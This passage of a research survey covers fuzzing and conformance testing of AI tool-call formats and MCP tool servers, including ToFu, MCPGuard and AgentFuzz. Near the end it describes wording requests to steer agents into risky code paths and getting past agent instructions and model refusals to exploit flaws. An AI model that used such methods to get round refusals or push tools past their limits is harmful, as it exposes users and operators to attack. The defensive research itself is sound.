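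Prompts alone work much less well for an unfamiliar nested format. Li, Chen and Yu (2026) gave ten models a made-up grammar for programs that steer a robot around a grid, whose keywords were meaningless words (*Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs*). The models had to turn written instructions into programs with up to ten levels of nesting. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote programs that followed the grammar in 68.5% of cases and that also behaved correctly in 60%. GPT-5.2's rates were 38% and 16%.

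Deeper nesting made the grammar much harder to follow. Mimo-V2-flash, one of the weaker models, followed it in 42% of cases with two levels of nesting and in 10% with twenty. Ordinary keywords raised its score at ten levels only slightly, from 21.5% to 24.5%. These results are most relevant to tools that take queries in their own nested language. A model that knows the language only from a description may send many malformed queries even without an attacker.

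### Valid calls with wrong values

Constrained decoding removes the format errors it covers, and several experiments have measured the errors that remain. Li, Dong and colleagues ran the XGrammar-2 decoder on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which models must turn requests into tool calls. With the decoder on, every call matched its schema.

| Model | Schema-valid without constraints | Correct without constraints | Correct with constraints |
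|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22% | 6% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41% | 33% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52% | 46% | 86% |

The constraints helped every model, but 14% to 67% of the results were still wrong. A test oracle that only compared calls with the schema would have passed every call. The diffusion models show the same pattern. In Dang and Ermon's tests on the part of the benchmark drawn from real users, constraints raised one model's accuracy from 64% to 71.5%.

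Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, examined which errors remain under constrained decoding. Five small models were each given 14 tasks, with and without constraints. Unconstrained, the models produced schema-valid output in 79% to 100% of tasks, and all five reached 100% with constraints. The constraints also removed some content errors. Two models had written the prices on a receipt as text, such as `"4.98"`, but gave the correct numbers when the decoder forced them to write numbers.

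The decoder could not prevent some other errors. One task required two calls, a web search and an email. The smallest model made only the search, with or without constraints, and the schema allowed this because it required only at least one call. Another model made both calls, but the body of its email was an empty numbered list, `1. 2. 3. 4. 5.` Chavan's scoring gave this full marks because it checked only for the right functions and their required arguments.

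With 14 tasks, one failure changes a model's score by seven percentage points. The models in all these experiments are also far smaller than those behind the leading agents, so their error rates are a poor guide to how often those agents fail. The schema's limitation applies to models of any size, however, because it cannot specify which of its permitted values the user meant.

### Comparing the specification with the software kits

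On the accepting side, most MCP servers leave the first checks to a software kit, a library that parses messages and compares them with the protocol's rules. If the kit lacks a check, so does every server built on it, unless the developer adds one. In *MCPGuard*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for missing checks in the official Python and TypeScript kits. Their tool, also called MCPGuard, needs the kits' code, so it is not a black-box method. It tests the rules for the protocol's own messages, but not those in individual tools' schemas, such as the limit on priorities in `add_event`.

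The specification states its rules in two forms, and MCPGuard treats each differently. The first is a JSON Schema for all the protocol's messages. MCPGuard breaks it down into single constraints, each with a message type, a field, a kind of rule and an expected value. One of them is:

```
(ModelPreferences, costPriority, range, [0, 1])
```

This field appears when a server asks the client to run its language model, and it indicates how much the model's cost matters. MCPGuard looks up the same field in the Python kit's code, finds it declared as an optional decimal number with no limits, and records a possible gap. It then builds a message that breaks the rule and passes it to the kit's real checking code, which accepted a value of 1001.

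A gap is a constraint in the specification that the kit does not enforce. Some apparent gaps are only differences in style, because a kit may check a field in another place or under another name. MCPGuard has explicit exceptions for the common cases, and the final test with a real message removes others. Of 44 possible gaps in this part of the analysis, 27 were real.

The specification's other rules are in ordinary prose and often concern the order of messages or what the two sides have agreed. For example, a server can request information from the user through a form or by sending a web address, but it must not send an address to a client that supports only forms. MCPGuard collected 485 such rules, found the functions in the kit that seemed relevant to each, and queried GPT-5.5 three times on whether the code left out the required check. If at least two of the three answers were yes, MCPGuard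 examined the surrounding code and, where possible, ran a test.

For the rule about forms and addresses, the kit checked only whether the client supported such requests, not which kind it supported. Most of the other problems the language model flagged were not real, and only 5 of 39 were confirmed. In one rejected case, a function did not check whether the connection was ready, but an outer layer of the kit had already checked.

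| Missing check | Python kit | TypeScript kit |
|---|---|---|
| Required field is present | 1 | 2 |
| Number is within its range | 3 | 0 |
| Text is a valid URI, such as a web address | 3 | 12 |
| Text is a valid URI template | 2 | 2 |
| Bytes have the right encoding | 2 | 0 |
| Rules stated in prose | 2 | 3 |
| **Total** | **13** | **19** |

The kits' developers reproduced and confirmed the findings. Seven of the gaps occur in both kits, so the 32 findings concern 25 different rules. The kits use different data-checking libraries, which explains some of the differences between them. The Python kit uses a special type for web addresses in 11 fields that the TypeScript kit treats as plain text. The TypeScript kit enforces the numeric ranges that the Python kit ignores.

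If a required field is missing, the kit fills in a default value and continues. The server's own code then receives a complete message and cannot detect that the sender omitted the field.

Of the 27 gaps that come from the schema, 21 concern formats, and these are open to dispute. In current JSON Schema, the `format` keyword is by default only a note about a value, which validators don't have to enforce. The audit of XGrammar, for example, ran its validators with format checks off. By that standard, only the three missing fields and the three numeric ranges are clear violations. A missing format check can still matter for security if a program later opens or displays the address, but it is weaker evidence that a kit is faulty.

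The tests also used the November 2025 version of the specification. A new version replaced it in July 2026, so the numbers may not hold for current kits.

*Compatibility at a Cost* (Yang, Bai and Lu, 2026) compared ten official kits with the June 2025 version of the specification and reported a much larger count. It found 1,270 cases in which a kit did not implement a clause, and a check of the method suggests that about 86% of these reports are correct. But only 59 of the 275 clauses (21.5%) are requirements that apply to everyone, and the rest are optional or conditional. A kit can therefore skip many clauses and still comply, so a test oracle that treated every skipped clause as a fault would raise many false alarms.

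### Why two black-box suites found nothing

Sun, Liu and colleagues ran two existing conformance suites on the same versions of the kits, and neither suite exposed any of the 32 gaps. Both are black-box suites that test a running server built with the kit. Both kits passed all 42 checks in the official MCP suite. They also passed every required check in a suite from the company Yaw Labs, which had 19 for the Python kit and 20 for the TypeScript kit.

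One reason is that the suites mostly send valid messages, because they mainly test whether a server starts up correctly, replies in the right form and supports the features it advertises. If every test uses a priority of 3, a server that accepts priorities up to 1,000 behaves the same as one that stops at 5, whereas a near-valid input such as 6 would reveal the difference.

The other reason is the test client. A client built with an official kit includes that kit's checks on outgoing messages. If a tester tries to send the calendar tool a priority of 6 and the client blocks it, the tester may take the resulting error as evidence that the server enforces its limit, even though the message never left the tester's machine. Sun, Liu and colleagues call this outcome "client-blocked" and avoided it by using a client that sends messages without checking them.

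This is a weakness of the two suites, not of black-box testing in general. A black-box fuzzer that sends its own raw messages could find some of the same gaps if its test oracle checks each reply against the schema. Some gaps, including the one in `costPriority`, involve messages that a server sends to a client, so the tester would have to act as the server.

A grammar miner would probably detect several of these gaps too. XVada, for example, would infer that a field accepts numbers far outside its declared range, and its pruning step would show that a field declared as required is optional. But testing the constraints directly takes fewer messages. The protocol's schema contains 254 constraints on fields, and each takes one or a few messages to test, whereas miners needed thousands of queries for plain JSON alone.

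Testing the schema's constraints one by one can reveal only declared rules that the software fails to enforce. It misses rules that the software enforces but the schema omits, such as the hidden identifier check in Verma's experiment, because each test starts from a published constraint. It also doesn't test the tool's own code, which can mishandle a value that satisfies every rule in the schema.

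### A probe of 32 public servers

Sun, Liu and colleagues then checked whether gaps in the TypeScript kit carry over to servers in actual use. They ran three tests on 32 public TypeScript servers from companies including Adobe, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, sending each server one malformed message per test. Two tests put an invalid address in the opening exchange, in which the client identifies itself. One gave it as the client's website and the other as the location of the client's icon. The third test requested a document using an invalid identifier.

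| Field | Accepted | Rejected | Searched, then "not found" | Not available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client's website | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Client's icon | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Document identifier | 1 | 15 | 5 | 11 |

Every server accepted both invalid addresses in the opening exchange. This would be expected if the servers inherited the gap from a shared kit, although a probe from outside cannot prove where the missing check belongs. The result covers only servers that completed the opening exchange, and they were not a random sample. It also does not show any harm, because a server may never use the client's website address.

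The document identifier is different because the server has to act on it. Of the 21 servers that offered documents, 15 rejected the malformed identifier. The researchers attribute this to checks in the individual servers, which can make up for a gap in the kit. In the other six, the identifier reached the code that looks up documents. Five of those servers searched for the document and reported that it was not found. A miner that counted "not found" as a rejection would infer a format rule that these five servers do not enforce.

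## Fuzzing campaigns against real tool servers

Each tool server publishes a JSON Schema for every tool, and a program can turn the schema directly into a generator of test inputs, so a fuzzer does not have to mine a grammar first. Testers had already used this approach on web services, which often publish similar descriptions of the requests they accept.

### Schema-driven fuzzing of web services

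*REST-ler* (Atlidakis, Godefroid and Polishchuk, 2018) presents a fuzzer, now spelled RESTler, that reads a service's Swagger (now OpenAPI) specification. The fuzzer converts each type of request into a small grammar of fixed text and gaps, then fills each gap from a short list of values, such as 0, 1 and −10 for an integer.

RESTler also works out which requests depend on others. If creating a blog post returns a number and deleting a post requires that number, the deletion has to come second. It starts with single requests, keeps those that the service accepts, and extends each with any request whose inputs are now available. The part of GitLab (a code-hosting service) that handles commits, or saved changes to code, had more than 21 million possible sequences of up to four requests, and RESTler kept 2,153. Discarding the rest makes it practical to test chains of calls, which fuzzers guided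 by coverage alone often miss.

To trigger one of the bugs, a user had to create a project and then submit a commit with an empty branch name, which made GitLab fail with an internal error. RESTler could recognize only internal server errors as faults, and Atlidakis and colleagues acknowledge that it would miss problems that the status code does not reveal, such as a leak of private information.

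Later tools added more checks. *Deriving Semantics-Aware Fuzzers from Web API Schemas* (Hatfield-Dodds and Dygalo, 2021) describes Schemathesis, which generates both valid and subtly invalid inputs. For the calendar tool's priority, it would turn the schema into a generator of whole numbers from 1 to 5. To get invalid inputs, it changes the schema and generates from the altered version, which might produce 6 or a piece of text. When several constraints overlap, Schemathesis first rewrites them as a simpler equivalent schema to avoid generating many inputs and discarding most of them.

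Schemathesis also checks replies against the specification. On 16 open-source web services, it reported 755 defects. Only 111 (15%) were internal server errors. Another 436 were status codes not listed in the specification, 152 were missing or wrong content types, and 52 were replies that did not match the declared schema. Hatfield-Dodds and Dygalo note that a more permissive schema would resolve some of these, so the total includes faults in the documentation as well as in the services.

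In a comparison with seven other fuzzers, Schemathesis found 1.4 to 4.5 times as many defects as the next-best fuzzer on each service, partly because it checks for more kinds of defect. On internal server errors alone, its lead ranged from narrow (15 against 13 on one service) to wide (80 against 17 on another).

*WuppieFuzz* (2025) combines coverage guidance with sequences of requests. It introduces nine ways to alter a test, eight of which change the sequence. One of them replaces an identifier from an earlier reply with a random value.

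### Early fuzzers for tool servers

MCP Server Fuzzer, an open-source program, applies the same idea to MCP. It discovers a server's tools, then sends realistic arguments followed by aggressive ones. It can also fuzz the protocol's own messages. The project's results page, *MCP Server Fuzz Results & Fuzzer Testing Guide*, has tables for three servers:

| Server | Tools | Calls | Errors | Success rate |
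|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome DevTools | 26 | 130 | 13 | 90% |
| DesktopCommanderMCP | 23 | 115 | 4 | 96.5% |
| MCP Server Chart | 14 | 50 | 49 | 2% |

The page labels the errors "vulnerabilities", but many of them are correct rejections. For example, the Chrome server rejected an unknown image format and an empty value for a true-or-false parameter. The chart server looks by far the most vulnerable because it rejected almost everything, although the page also describes its input validation favorably. Some of its errors may be real faults, since the page mentions time-outs and failures while drawing charts. Under this scoring, a server that accepted every hostile argument would have a success rate of 100%.

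The page's summary also doesn't match its tables. The summary gives more than 75 tools, more than 650 runs and an average success rate above 90%, while the tables total 63 tools and 295 runs, with a success rate of 78%.

IBM's *Fuzz Testing* documents the test suite for ContextForge, a gateway between agents and tool servers. The suite tests the gateway's own code, not the tools behind it. It includes 51 tests that generate random inputs for the message checks and related code, and it also uses Schemathesis, RESTler and the coverage-guided fuzzer Atheris. Most of the random tests pass if the code handles an input or raises an expected type of error, and fail on any other error.

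The documentation describes two kinds of issue. In the first, the function that checks JSON-RPC messages assumed that every message was a JSON object, and crashed on valid JSON of another type, such as a bare number. The recorded fix changed the tests, which now give the function only objects. The example test in the documentation also lists this type of error as expected, so the crash could remain in the code while the tests pass. In the second, some data models accepted values the developers hadn't intended to allow, such as an empty authentication type.

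One of the security tests sends database commands disguised as ordinary text, and its oracle counts the test as passed if the server reports success, rejects the input or requires a login. The test would therefore pass even if the server ran the hidden command and reported success, or if it required a login every time and the input never reached the code that handles the text.

### When a successful call is the fault

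A crash is a poor test oracle for tools because many security flaws leave the program running normally. Suppose a tool is described as reading files only within one folder, but an agent asks for a file elsewhere on the disk and the tool returns it. Nothing crashes, and the call is schema-valid because the schema requires only that the path be a string. The only evidence of a fault is that the tool's behavior doesn't match its description.

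Some fuzzers look for warning signs in the reply. The scanner in *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) sends malformed protocol messages and reports a finding when the error message reveals internal file paths or details of the program's code. A fuzzer could also check replies the way Schemathesis does, because the current version of MCP lets developers use the newer JSON Schema vocabulary to describe a tool's output as well as its input, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Neither check would catch the misplaced file, which arrives in an ordinary, well-formed reply.

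*ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) takes the limits from the description itself. Its fuzzer, also called ToFu, has a list of 74 security checks, most based on a public catalogue of software weaknesses. For each tool, the fuzzer gives the name, description and schema to a language model, GPT-4.1, which selects the relevant checks and decides how the tool should respond if a check flags an input. The model then adapts stock examples of hostile values to the tool's schema, producing about 11 sets of arguments on average to serve as seed inputs.

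Atheris then mutates the arguments for 60 seconds per tool, without further input from the language model, and keeps those that reach new code, while the checks examine each call. At the median speed of about 43 calls a second, that is roughly 2,600 calls per tool. Eleven checks always run, 35 run when relevant evidence appears, such as an opened file, and 27 run only if the language model selects them. One more is listed but never runs.

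ToFu takes the structure of each call from the declared schema rather than from a mined grammar. It mutates argument values but not the JSON text around them, so it hardly tests how a server parses malformed JSON. Most calls are therefore schema-valid, although the seeds deliberately include a few values of the wrong type. ToFu runs a local copy of each server and measures which code each call reaches, so it is not a black-box fuzzer.

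ToFu can check a call in two ways. On Python servers, it can record what the tool does by monitoring 21 kinds of operation, including opening files, starting programs and contacting other computers. If a tool should stay within one folder, ToFu finds the true location of every file the tool opens and reports any outside that folder.

It cannot observe JavaScript servers in this way, so there it mostly relies on whether the tool accepted an input that it should have refused. For an input x, ToFu reports a violation if

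V(x) ∧ ¬Reject(T(x)),

where V(x) means that a check considers x invalid or malicious, and Reject(T(x)) means that the tool T rejected it. What counts as a rejection depends on the tool. A tool that fetches web pages should return an error for a forbidden address, while a search tool might properly return an empty list. If a tool's purpose is to process arbitrary text, the language model can tell ToFu to ignore the check.

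Ananto and colleagues illustrate this with a JavaScript tool that takes screenshots of web pages. The server checked only that its input was a properly formed address. When ToFu supplied the address of a file on the server's own disk, the tool returned an image of the file and reported success. The schema allowed this address, and only the word "webpage" in the description ruled it out.

This method can be wrong because it relies on a language model to determine what the description implies. ToFu reported 508 candidate bugs. For 182 of them, the only evidence was that the tool accepted a forbidden input. For the other 326, ToFu detected the dangerous operation itself or found hostile text unchanged in the output.

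### From 13,875 records to 273 servers

Ananto and colleagues began with a public collection of MCP projects. Most dropped out before testing:

| Stage | Projects left |
|---|---|
| Records in the collection | 13,875 |
| Distinct GitHub projects with at least ten stars, neither archived nor clients | 2,222 |
| Written in Python or JavaScript | 1,847 |
| At least one tool found in the code | 1,404 |
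| Installed and listed its tools | 482 |
| ToFu could call at least one tool | 417 |
| At least one call succeeded | 273 |

Most of the servers lost after installation crashed at startup or needed credentials or outside services. The 273 that remained therefore overrepresent servers that work on their own, and a tool connected to a company's email or customer records would probably have been excluded.

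A server needed only one successful call to be included. On one server for Sitecore, a website management system, ToFu called all 123 tools, but only one ever succeeded because the others failed at login. The 273 servers contain 3,405 tools, but ToFu called only about 1,500 of them in each of three repeated runs, so the results provide little information about the rest.

### The 253 verified bugs

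ToFu reported 508 candidate bugs in 147 servers. Ananto and colleagues reproduced the candidates, read the code and considered what each server was meant to do. They rejected 103 as not vulnerable and removed 152 duplicates. This left 253 bugs, affecting 343 tools in 118 servers, or 43% of the servers tested.

| Type of bug | What the tool does | Bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected output | Returns code-like text from its input unchanged | 115 |
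| Path traversal | Reads or writes files outside the permitted folder | 64 |
| Log injection | Copies line breaks from its input into a log, which can create false entries | 58 |
| Server-side request forgery | Contacts internal addresses chosen by the caller | 7 |
| Data exfiltration | Reads a sensitive file and sends its contents out | 5 |
| Command injection | Runs part of its input as a system command | 3 |
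| Leftover temporary file | Does not delete a file it created | 1 |

Reflected output and log injection make up 173 of the 253 bugs (68%). How much harm they do depends on what happens to the text afterwards. Reflected output can be dangerous if a browser displays it, because the browser may run it as code. By the researchers' guidelines, log injection has a low impact when the log is only for debugging. The breakdown does not separate low-impact cases from more serious ones. Of the other 80 bugs, 79 give the caller improper access to files, internal addresses or system commands. These 79 are a better measure of how often ToFu finds flaws that are harmful in themselves.

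The totals also depend on the list of checks. Ananto and colleagues added the checks for reflected output and data exfiltration during development, after a run revealed bugs that no existing check covered. These two types account for 120 of the 253 bugs. ToFu can report only violations that someone has written a check for, so it may have missed others. In the first of the three repeated runs, 39 of the 74 checks never fired, mostly because few of these servers perform the operations those checks cover, such as parsing untrusted XML.

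The researchers verified the bugs themselves and do not report any responses from the servers' developers. Independent confirmation would be especially useful where the dispute is over what behavior a description specifies.

### Comparison with five other analyzers

Ananto and colleagues ran five other analyzers on the same 273 servers. ToolFuzz and VIPER-MCP use an agent to call tools, and VIPER-MCP also traces how data moves through the code. Cisco's MCP Scanner examines descriptions and code without running the tools, and CodeQL applies general security rules to the code. The fifth was the language model Claude Sonnet 5, which reviewed each tool once.

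| Analyzer | Servers flagged | Also flagged by ToFu |
|---|---|---|
| ToFu, after manual review | 118 | |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 119 | 71 |
| CodeQL | 95 | 56 |
| ToolFuzz | 92 | 56 |
| VIPER-MCP, tracing stage | 48 | 36 |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 46 | 23 |
| Any of the five | 198 | 110 |

ToFu flagged eight servers that no other analyzer did, while the other analyzers together flagged 88 that ToFu did not. These counts cannot show which analyzer is best, because ToFu's count includes only what remained after manual review, and the comparable raw count would be 147. The other counts are unreviewed reports, although VIPER-MCP's agent confirmed an exploit in 11 of its 48 servers.

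The analyzers also look for different things. Some of Cisco's rules flag a tool if words in its description suggest a powerful ability, such as running scripts or sending email, whether or not the tool handles its input safely. ToolFuzz looks for tools that an agent cannot use correctly. So two analyzers can flag the same server for unrelated reasons.

Fuzzing campaigns can also differ in what they count as a fault. VIPER-MCP reported an exploit in a tool for running AppleScript, a scripting language for Apple computers, after its agent used the tool to read a system file. ToFu made more than 2,000 successful calls to the same tool without raising an alert, because the tool is meant to run scripts. Such a tool's safety depends on who may call it and what permissions it runs with, which testing its arguments cannot determine.

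About a fifth of the servers that only the code analyzers flagged had problems that ToFu could not observe by sending one input at a time. These included overly permissive web security settings and race conditions between two file operations.

### Removing parts of ToFu

Ananto and colleagues measured how much each part of ToFu contributes by running it on all 273 servers with some parts removed. They did not review these results by hand, so the numbers are counts of candidate bugs. They ran the complete version three times and each of the others once.

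| Version | Candidates | Change | Path traversal | Reflected output and log injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete (average of three runs) | 430 | | 101 | 279 |
| Language model selects checks but writes no seeds | 396 | −8% | 91 | 257 |
| Language model writes seeds but selects no checks | 311 | −28% | 0 | 301 |
| No language model | 293 | −32% | 0 | 289 |
| No seeds at all | 244 | −43% | 1 | 195 |

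When a simple program wrote the seeds instead of the language model, filling in each schema from the same stock of hostile values, the fuzzer did almost as well. Most of the benefit of seeds therefore came from the stock values and the schema. With no seeds at all, the fuzzer had to find hostile values by chance, and it found almost no path traversal bugs.

The 32% drop in candidates without a language model understates the loss. All but four of the 293 remaining candidates were reflected output or log injection, which ToFu checks for on every tool. All the candidates for path traversal, server-side request forgery and command injection disappeared. The experiment shows the value of choosing suitable checks, but it doesn't show that a language model is needed, since a person could also choose them by hand.

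The percentages might be different for verified bugs. For example, each complete run produced 38 to 46 candidates for server-side request forgery, but the main campaign had only seven verified bugs of this type. Duplicates account for some of the difference. On one WordPress server, ToFu reported 13 candidates that turned out to be one bug.

Turning on all the checks for every tool did not slow ToFu down, but it more than doubled the number of reports. On the tools that ToFu had not flagged before, more than 90% of the reports were false. This version also exposed 13 real bugs that the normal version had missed. Five were in one JavaScript server, where the language model had chosen a check that works only on Python servers.

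Without monitoring what the tools do, the first complete run would have missed 63 of its 436 candidates, and nearly all of those 63 were on Python servers.

### Variation between runs

The three complete runs found 436, 428 and 427 candidates, but only 342 appeared in all three. For any two runs, between 75% and 81% of the candidates found in either run appeared in both. The researchers had stored the language model's answers and used the same ones each time, so the differences came from the fuzzer. If ToFu finds nothing in a tool during one run, another run may still find a bug there.

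Longer runs helped a little. ToFu found 231 of the 253 verified bugs within its usual 60 seconds per tool. The other 22 appeared only in longer runs on 34 of the servers, between 111 seconds and 70 minutes into testing a tool. ToFu did not run longer on the other 239 servers, so they may contain more bugs that only a longer run would find. On the 34 servers, 73% of tools reached at least 90% of their final code coverage within the first minute.

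### Calls that never reach the tool's logic

Lack of access to tool code limited ToFu more than running time did. Of the servers that another analyzer flagged but ToFu did not, about 63% failed to start, hung at startup, or rejected every input at a schema, credential or format check, so ToFu never reached the code that does the tool's work. Ananto and colleagues expect that seeds with the required identifiers would let ToFu reach that code in some of these servers.

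A mined grammar might also help when the schema omits an identifier's format, but it could not supply a password or a real customer's identifier. The published 63% combines all these causes, so it does not show how many servers were out of reach because of an undocumented format.

ToFu also tests each tool separately, so it cannot deliberately create a record with one tool and pass the record's ID to another, as RESTler could on web services in 2018. Ananto and colleagues leave this to future work and suggest matching some tools' outputs to other tools' inputs.

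During ToFu's tests, one server deleted files outside its workspace, another followed a path outside its permitted folder, and a third closed terminal sessions that did not belong to it. A fourth, DesktopCommanderMCP, started processes without limit. It had the highest success rate of the three servers previously tested with MCP Server Fuzzer. Ananto and colleagues cite these incidents as a reason to run such fuzzers only in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can affect.

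### No direct test of mined grammars

Four differently worded arXiv searches on 6 December 2026 found no study that mines a grammar for tool calls and uses it for fuzzing. Searches of the wider web covered only fuzzers that use declared schemas, so a grammar-mining project may have been published elsewhere.

Earlier work has already raised the idea of combining the two approaches. Atlidakis and colleagues described learning grammars from sample inputs as complementary to their own work. For services without a specification, they suggested inferring one from recorded traffic. In the closest experiment, Arefin and colleagues mined a grammar for Liquid templates and used it to fuzz the template engine, but the experiment did not involve tool calls. Kamath and colleagues published a grammar for tool calls, but they wrote it by hand and used it to control agents, not to fuzz tools.

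Two other projects learn about tools in ways that resemble parts of grammar mining. *AgenTest* (2026) uses a language model to extract testable rules from tool definitions and an agent's instructions. Some rules limit the arguments of a single call, and others concern the order of calls. For example, if a tool needs an input that only another tool can provide, the other tool must be called first. In a second check, the model discards this rule if the user could supply the input directly. The model also proposes undocumented rules based on general knowledge of the field. Because the rules come from documents and general knowledge, they describe what should happen, whereas a mined grammar would describe what the tool accepts.

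*Lightweight Tool Probing* (2026) comes closer to learning from a tool's behaviour. Before an agent starts work, the system calls the tools in a sandbox and stores each response with the call that produced it. These records are meant to help the agent avoid mistakes, such as passing a file name to a tool that needs an identifier from an earlier call. The system keeps them as examples and does not turn them into a grammar or search for flaws. A grammar miner would also face a problem noted in the paper, that a call that works in one state of the environment may fail in another.

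## Experiments that reach tools through an agent

The fuzzers in the previous section mostly send arguments straight to a tool. In other experiments, a language model writes the call, and the tester can influence the arguments only through the wording of a request. This is closer to what an outside attacker can do, but each test is slower, costs more and is less certain to reach its target.

### From a request to an argument

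The model may not call the tool the tester intended. In one *ToolFuzz* experiment (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025), 492 requests written for one kind of tool led an agent to call another kind.

The usual ways of varying an input also stop working. Changing a few characters in a request to an agent usually either leaves its meaning alone or destroys it, whereas the same change to a JSON message produces a slightly different message. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Make Agent Defeat Agent* that requests to an agent have no fixed structure for a fuzzer to exploit. Milev and colleagues ran the fuzzer American Fuzzy Lop on an agent's tool for several hours, and it produced no realistic requests.

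Even when the model picks the right tool, it may change the argument. Sun and colleagues used VIPER-MCP to test a tool that expected a web address containing a project number but never checked that this part of the address was a number. When a test request put other text there, the agent replaced the text with an ordinary number. With another tool, the agent kept neutralizing the punctuation that made the argument dangerous, and the test took eight rounds of revised requests to succeed.

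Such corrections do not stop every attacker. Ananto and colleagues describe how an attacker can get a model to pass on a prepared tool call word for word, and argue that tools must treat every argument from a model as untrusted.

### Gaps in a tool's documentation

Milev and colleagues' tool, also called ToolFuzz, tests whether a tool's description gives a model enough information to use the tool correctly. It targets reliability problems, not security flaws, and uses separate methods to find errors and wrong answers.

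To find errors, ToolFuzz first runs the tool without an agent. It passes in objects that record what the code does with them, such as splitting a string at a certain word or reading it as JSON. It then generates arguments that fit these patterns. This method resembles a small part of grammar mining, although it needs a copy of the tool that the tester can run. In the paper's example, a map search tool fails on queries of 100 characters or more, a limit its description does not mention.

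ToolFuzz keeps the arguments that cause errors and prompts the agent's model to call the tool with each of them. If the model refuses after reading the documentation, ToolFuzz drops the argument. For each remaining argument, a language model writes a plausible user request containing it, and ToolFuzz records a failure if the tool also produces an error when the agent handles that request.

| Method | Requests tested | Requests that caused an error | Distinct errors |
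|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFuzz | 3,297 | 999 | 41 |
| GPT-4o with the documentation | 28,824 | 11,326 | 38 |
| GPT-4o with the documentation and code | 20,440 | 6,939 | 42 |

ToolFuzz found about as many distinct errors as the simpler methods, using a ninth to a sixth as many requests. Milev and colleagues say that this part has no false positives, because every recorded error really occurred. But the code is not necessarily at fault. Rejecting a long query may be the correct behavior for the map tool, in which case only its description needs fixing.

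Together, the three methods found errors caused by wrongly formatted arguments in 15 of the 33 tools that the researchers had written for this test, but in only 2 of 32 public tools. Undocumented formats, which a mined grammar would help with, were therefore uncommon among these public tools, many of which are search tools that accept almost any text.

ToolFuzz looks for wrong answers by sending an agent several wordings of the same question. The tool being tested returned 465 kilometres for some of five wordings of a question about the driving distance from Paris to Lyon, and 939 for the others. ToolFuzz reports a wrong answer only if the tool's arguments and outputs both differ between wordings and a language model judges the agent's answer to be unlike an expected one. The expected answer is the majority answer from a language model.

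ToolFuzz reported 1,156 of 2,521 requests as failures. The researchers checked these reports by hand and found 622 real failures and 534 false alarms, so 46% of the reports were wrong. In two simpler methods, GPT-4o wrote the requests and judged the answers without an expected answer for comparison. Over 90% of their reports were wrong, and they found only 11 and 15 real failures.

For the calendar tool, ToolFuzz could detect the inconsistency if the model converted "top priority" to 1 and "most urgent" to 5. If the model wrote 5 every time, the arguments would agree and ToolFuzz would report nothing.

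A grammar miner would miss another of its findings. A tool for searching medical papers accepts a special notation for dates, but its description did not mention this. When asked for papers from 2020, the agent added the year to its search words, and the tool returned a paper from 2024. The search service accepts queries with or without the notation, so checking only whether it accepts a query would not reveal that the two forms have different meanings.

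### Working back from risky code

Liu and colleagues' fuzzer, AgentFuzz, is designed to find security flaws. It starts from a list of operations that are dangerous if an outsider controls their input, such as running code, querying a database or contacting a web address. In 20 open-source agents, it found 828 places in the code that call one of these operations. It traces which functions lead to each place. A language model then reads the names of those functions and writes a request that should make the agent use them. For a function called `calculator`, it might ask for a sum.

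AgentFuzz runs the request, records which functions the agent's program calls, and gives the request a score:

F = 0.5 S + 0.5/x − P

S is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how well the recorded functions match the target. The distance x is the number of steps through the code left before the risky operation, and P is a penalty that grows each time the fuzzer reuses the same request or path. Until a request reaches the risky operation, x is at least 1, so the distance can add at most 0.5 to the score, while the rating can add up to 5. The search therefore depends mostly on the language model's rating.

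AgentFuzz then revises the best request. If the agent used the wrong function, a language model rewrites the request. If the agent used the right function but a condition in the code blocked the argument, AgentFuzz calculates a value that would satisfy the condition. It then finds the longest piece of text that appears in both the request and the argument, and replaces that piece with the new value. This would presumably work badly when the agent's model paraphrases the data.

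AgentFuzz reports a flaw only when a harmless test value from the request reaches the risky operation. It reported 34 flaws in 14 of the 20 agents, and a manual review found no false alarms. LLMSmith, an earlier tool that analyses code to find possible paths, found 10 of the same flaws and raised 332 false alarms. By publication, 23 of AgentFuzz's findings had identifiers from CVE, a public catalogue of security flaws.

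When the researchers turned off all revisions and used only the first requests, AgentFuzz still found 25 of the 34 flaws. Most of its success therefore came from analysing the code and writing a suitable request, and the fuzzing loop found the other nine.

Liu and colleagues report that AgentFuzz found 97% of known flaws, but 34 of the 35 flaws on their reference list came from AgentFuzz itself. Their manual check of 83 places that AgentFuzz had classified as safe is more informative. User input could not reach the risky operation in 78 of them, strict checks protected four, and one was vulnerable. At that rate, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten flaws, although a single case cannot support a precise estimate. AgentFuzz tests one message at a time, but the missed flaw needed two, because the agent stored text from the first and used it while handling the second.

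A harmless test value can also get through where the model would block a harmful one. The researchers therefore tried to exploit all 34 flaws by hand and succeeded each time. In 14 cases, they first had to get around restrictions in the agent's instructions or the model's refusals. Some developers had relied on telling the model to reject risky requests, which was not an adequate substitute for a check in the code.

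This kind of search finds only the flaws its test oracle can detect. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* describes AgentDoS, a fuzzer that also steers agents with natural language but looks for requests that use excessive resources. It found 36 flaws in 16 of 20 agents.

### Confirming flaws in tool servers

VIPER-MCP applies a similar approach to MCP servers. It first analyses a server's code for paths from a tool's parameters to operations that run system commands, contact web addresses or open files. A second pass identifies which tool contains each path, so the tester knows which tool the agent should call. This produces a list of suspected flaws.

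A language model then writes four differently worded requests for each suspected flaw, and an agent connected to the running server handles them. Using evidence from a monitor inside the server, another model gives each request one rating for whether the agent chose the right tool and another for how far the argument got towards the risky operation. If the agent chose the wrong tool, the next round changes the wording around the argument; otherwise, it changes the argument itself.

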